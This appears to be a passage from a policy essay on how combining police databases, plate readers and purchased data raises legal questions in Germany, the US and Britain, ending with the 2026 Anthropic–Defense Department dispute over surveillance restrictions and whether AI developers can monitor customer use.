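The top row of the table is close to the earlier distinction between making a task faster and making it possible. The word "realistically" matters because some tasks are possible in principle but would take too long for anyone to do. A detective could watch thirty hours of footage to find the red pickup, but no force would spend fifteen years of staff time identifying the people behind 10,000 anonymous accounts. Software that identifies them therefore reveals more than the police could realistically have learned.

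An official reviewing a new connection could ask which records it adds, whose they are, what kinds of search it allows, and what the police must show before they run one. The answers might differ for three searches on the same system:

- Finding the pickup near the school on Tuesday evening probably belongs in the top row, if the search is limited to a few cameras and hours.
- Ranking the driver's "associates" from a month of plate reads and adding their arrests and relatives is more serious. It draws in neighbors and produces guesses about relationships that no record contains.
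- Searching every driver's movements for unusual patterns probably belongs in the bottom row, since it starts without a suspect and covers mostly innocent people.

The judgment would not settle these cases directly, because it concerned the prevention of crime, and German police investigate past crimes under a separate law. Lawyers could also disagree about what staff could realistically have found by hand. The volunteer test outlined earlier could provide evidence on this if one group of analysts had the joined records and another had the separate files.

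This approach deals better with the fourth database than product rules do. Adding names, phone numbers and relatives changes the kind and amount of data, so the police may need stronger grounds even if the software and its purpose stay the same. Pfeffer notes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (2026) that police analysis tools will regularly count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act too, but that classification doesn't determine when an officer may run a search.

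Some lawyers think the judgment's scrutiny starts too late. Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that permanently merging police files is a serious intrusion even before anyone analyses them. The merged pool includes data on victims, witnesses and people with no part in a crime, and the laws set no time limits for keeping this data in it.

Botta's argument fits the definition of capability used here, because staff can search the files successfully as soon as they are joined, whether or not anyone tries. The police could reply that they are not allowed to search the joined files without proper grounds, and this reply is much stronger if the software enforces the rule. In *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, a submission on Hesse's revised law, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) argue that only the technical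 implementation determines how deep the intrusion goes. A court that reads only the statute may therefore misjudge the intrusion.

### What German legislatures and courts have done since

The judgment did not slow the spread of these systems. In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, Bäuerle (2026) describes a wave of new federal and state legislation and notes that the court had asked for improvements instead of a ban, as it had in almost three dozen earlier decisions on police and intelligence data. A legislature could read the judgment as instructions for writing a valid law.

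The court had allowed legislatures either to limit the data and methods or to require stronger grounds. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of the first option, particularly the choice of which databases to include. Leaving out witness statements would protect witnesses even if an officer misjudged the danger, while a strict threshold would not.

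GFF challenged Hesse's revised law in June 2024 and has also challenged a Bavarian law. It lists both cases as pending. According to GFF, Bavaria's police had used their Palantir platform for at least a year without a legal basis. In February 2026 the court declined to hear a complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia's law, which the state had amended extensively a few months earlier. Netzpolitik's *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* reports that Saxony has since passed a broad police law and that opposition parties in Berlin have challenged that state's law in its constitutional court.

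The Bundestag voted in July 2026 to let the federal police use live face recognition, according to taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026). A mishap in that vote sent the law back to parliament, and it passed both chambers on September 25, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026).

Separate bills would let federal police and investigators analyze data across databases. Koever (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, reported that experts at a September hearing considered them unconstitutional, but the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026) reports views ranging from approval to complete rejection. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, objects that the bill on criminal investigations sets low thresholds and does not require a judge's approval. The powers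 were still only planned on October 20, according to the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026).

GFF (2026) also warns that the drafts would let police send data to private companies to train AI. A model trained on police files might retain some of their contents, and disconnecting the model from the database would not remove them.

### The mosaic theory in American courts

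American courts usually examine police actions one at a time. If watching a car at one junction is not a search under the Fourth Amendment, then watching it at the next isn't either, and neither are the two together. Under the mosaic theory, by contrast, a series of observations can amount to a search even though no single one does, because together they reveal more than each does separately.

A federal appeals court used this reasoning in 2010, in the GPS case that reached the Supreme Court as *Jones*. The appeals court said that a stranger might see any one of a driver's trips, but nobody would see all of them for a month. The Supreme Court decided *Jones* mainly on the ground that police had physically attached the device to the car, but five justices wrote or joined opinions expressing concern about long-term tracking itself.

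In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority of the Court applied a similar idea to phone records. The police had obtained 12,898 location points covering 127 days of one man's movements. The Court held that getting at least seven days of such records was a search, which generally requires a warrant. It did not say whether getting fewer days would be. It also said it was not calling into question conventional tools such as security cameras, but it did not consider software that searches thousands of cameras at once.

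The Baltimore case involved something closer to a connected system. In 2020, planes photographed most of the city for hours each day, at a resolution that showed each person only as a dot. Analysts could follow a dot from a crime scene and use street cameras and plate readers to identify the person. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled 8–7 that searching the stored pictures without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. The city had argued that the pictures showed only anonymous dots, but the majority considered what police could deduce by combining them with other information. By the same reasoning, a police force could not defend a plate-reader network by saying that the cameras don't identify the cars' owners.

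#### Where is the line?

Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012) that courts should reject the mosaic theory because they could not apply it consistently. They would have to decide how long surveillance must last, which methods count, how to combine them, and which evidence to exclude when an investigation that began lawfully later became a search.

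Suppose one officer looks up three sightings of the red pickup on Monday, a colleague looks up twenty more on Wednesday, and an analyst adds the owner's arrest record on Friday. If these steps together amount to a search, it is unclear who carried it out or when they should have asked for a warrant. The first officer could not have known what the others would do.

Kerr is right that any numerical limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but courts set such limits elsewhere. The Supreme Court generally gives police 48 hours to get a judge's probable cause ruling after arresting someone without a warrant, though the Constitution doesn't specify a number of hours. A limit on each query would also be easier to follow than a limit on a whole investigation. For example, a rule could require a warrant to retrieve more than two days of one car's movements, with the software adding up the days retrieved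 by different officers.

Kerr prefers that legislatures write such rules, and the German case gives some support for this. The German court examined the power before most of the possible searches had happened and told lawmakers what to specify. An American judge usually reviews one search, months later, in a criminal defendant's case. People whose records came up in the search but who were never charged may never learn of it.

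### The 2026 rulings on plate readers

In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie* that the Fourth Amendment limits police searches of historical phone locations held by technology companies. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether this reasoning applies to license plates.

On October 1, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma relied heavily on *Chatrie* to throw out Flock evidence in a methamphetamine case (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*). A deputy had searched for the defendant's car without a warrant, apparently only because it had a California plate. The search returned a month of records, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill described such searches as "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice". Flock expects a higher court to overturn the ruling (Constantin, 2026, *US judge rules a warrantless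 Flock search was unconstitutional*).

In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and refused to exclude plate-reader evidence against a man accused of transporting a minor for sex. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Lewis relied on the principle from *Knotts*, the 1983 beeper case, that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. Another district court had ruled in September that using Flock cameras is not a search, according to Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026).

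Commentators disagree about whether legal challenges to warrantless Flock camera use will succeed. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent federal and state cases indicate the cameras are unconstitutional. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) describes such challenges as unlikely to succeed. Smalley notes that Hill's ruling broke with a consistent pattern of decisions favoring the police and does not bind other courts. For now, whether an officer needs a warrant may depend on which judge hears the case.

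The police can reasonably point to the amount of data. The phone records in *Carpenter* contained about 101 points a day, whereas fifty plate sightings in a month is fewer than two a day. But even a few sightings can reveal a great deal if one is outside an abortion clinic. The number will also rise as cities add cameras, so a rule based on today's count could be out of date within a few years.

These rulings mostly concern how many plate reads police may retrieve. They don't settle whether joining a few reads to an identity database, an arrest file and a list of relatives could count as a search when each lookup alone does not. A system like OS Investigate would raise that question directly.

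### Approval by city councils

City councils can decide on surveillance tools before police use them. Seattle's 2017 ordinance requires departments to write an impact report on a surveillance technology and get the council's approval. New York's POST Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy for each technology and accept public comments, but the council doesn't vote on its use.

A council that reviews each technology separately may never consider what analysts could do with the combination. Seattle partly avoided this in 2024 by reviewing the software for a real-time crime center separately from the new street cameras that would feed into it, so the council could examine the connection itself. The impact reports used in these reviews describe a system's data, uses and safeguards, but they don't measure how often analysts can find someone with it. Their descriptions of the data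 sources can also become outdated when the police connect a new one.

In 2022, New York's inspector general for the police found that the police had in some cases covered several technologies with a single policy. They had also described the technologies in language too general to show what each could do or who received the data. The inspector general recommended separate policies for individual technologies.

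That would make each tool easier to examine, but it would not by itself show what the tools can do together. Covering two tools in one document doesn't assess their combination either. New York's police have a policy for their Domain Awareness System, which combines cameras, plate readers and police records. A useful assessment of that system would list every source, identify the searches that became possible when the police connected them, and report how well those searches work.

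Councils can also refuse to pay for plate readers. Tokson reports that more than 80 American cities have canceled or declined to renew their contracts. This removes the local cameras, but the city's police may still be able to search a neighboring county's network or buy similar data.

### State laws on plate readers

State laws can apply to every police department and vendor in the state. Many limit how long police may keep license plate reads, which restricts how far back police can search, whatever software they use. New Hampshire has long required police to delete a read within three minutes unless it produces a match. Virginia set a 21-day limit in 2025. Washington State adopted the same limit in 2026 and restricted what agencies may use plate-reading cameras for.

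If the fifty sightings in the Oklahoma search were spread evenly over thirty days, a 21-day limit would have left about 35 of them, and Flock's new seven-day default about 12. New Hampshire's rule would usually have left none, though an alert for a stolen car would still work. The 21-day laws leave most of the capability in place. They may also give police more time than they need to find a recently seen truck, but a hit-and-run victim may take two weeks to remember part of a plate.

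A retention limit works only if it applies to every copy of the data. If an analyst exports license plate records to a case file, or a vendor copies them into another product, someone has to delete those copies too. A law on plate readers may not cover a commercial database of vehicle sightings that a repossession company compiled with its own cameras.

### Britain's plans for police biometrics

Britain has had no single statute on police face recognition, and forces have relied on common law, data protection law, human rights law and police guidance. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework for face recognition and similar technologies, including stronger oversight. It also considered linking the safeguards required to the seriousness of the use, an approach similar to Germany's. At the same time, the government planned to increase the number of live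 face recognition vans from ten to fifty.

A framework built around biometrics would cover the Essex police cameras but might miss the tool that searches plate-reader records for drug gangs, because a journey is not a biometric characteristic. The Home Office's reference to "similar technologies" leaves room for a broader rule. If lawmakers regulated searches for people whom the police have not yet identified, the same safeguards could apply to searches by face, car or pattern of journeys.

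### Data that the government can buy

Police and intelligence agencies can avoid some limits on collecting data by buying it. *Carpenter* concerned records that the government had compelled phone companies to hand over. Agencies have argued that they need no warrant to buy similar information from a data broker, because the broker sells it willingly and other customers can buy it too. In a 2022 report released in 2023, advisers to the US director of national intelligence acknowledged that commercially available data can reveal sensitive details about people that agencies could once obtain only through targeted collection.

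In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying certain records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate did not pass it. Supporters of buying data argue that it would be odd to forbid police from using information that an advertiser or a foreign government can buy. This is a fair point about a single record, but police, unlike advertisers, can combine the data they buy with arrest files and send an officer to someone's home.

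### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026, this gap in the law became the subject of a contract dispute. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Defense Department but did not permit their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted its AI suppliers to allow use for "all lawful purposes". On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to remove the two restrictions.

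Amodei wrote that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He argued that if such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI.

The Defense Department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as illegal. It also said that a company should not decide how the military uses lawful tools. This second argument is serious because voters can replace a government but not a company's executives, and a supplier that can forbid one lawful use could forbid others. Military planners also need to know that a tool will be available during an operation.

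But the statement that mass surveillance is illegal does not resolve Amodei's example. If an agency lawfully buys a million people's location records and uses a model to find everyone who regularly visits a mosque, critics would call this mass surveillance, while government lawyers might call it analysis of commercial data. A contract that allows "all lawful purposes" adds no protection beyond existing law. Anthropic's restriction could cover uses that the law does not prohibit, but only for its own models, and its meaning would depend on how the parties defined "mass".

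On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures, finding them probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public position. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a different law while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary and concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, and neither decided whether the government may use AI to analyze purchased data about Americans.

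OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department within hours of Trump's order. The agreement allowed the department to use OpenAI's systems for all lawful purposes. After criticism, OpenAI published added terms under which the department would not intentionally use the systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. These terms address purchased data more directly than the original wording did. They could still allow an analysis of a foreign target that also processes many Americans' records, because surveillance of those Americans might not count as intentional.

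#### Can a developer see what its model is connected to?

A contract that restricts surveillance is useful only if somebody can tell when the customer breaks it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may see each request and the records sent with it, but may not know where the records came from. A table of times and places looks much the same whether an agency bought it from a broker, obtained it with a warrant or collected it abroad. The developer may also be unable to tell what the requests are for if the customer's software splits the work into small steps.

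On a classified network, a developer may see even less, or nothing. OpenAI said it would keep its models in the cloud, run its own safety software and involve employees with security clearances. These arrangements could reveal some misuse, such as a direct request to list the members of a protest group. But OpenAI would not see the whole connected system unless the department also disclosed which databases it had joined and what happened to the answers.

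A contract could require the customer to list its data sources, report each new one, and let cleared auditors compare the list with the system's settings and search logs. An intelligence agency would probably resist giving a company such a list, for good security reasons. An inspector general or a court could hold the list instead and check the use of every supplier's model. Otherwise, an agency whose supplier objects could connect the same databases to a competitor's model.
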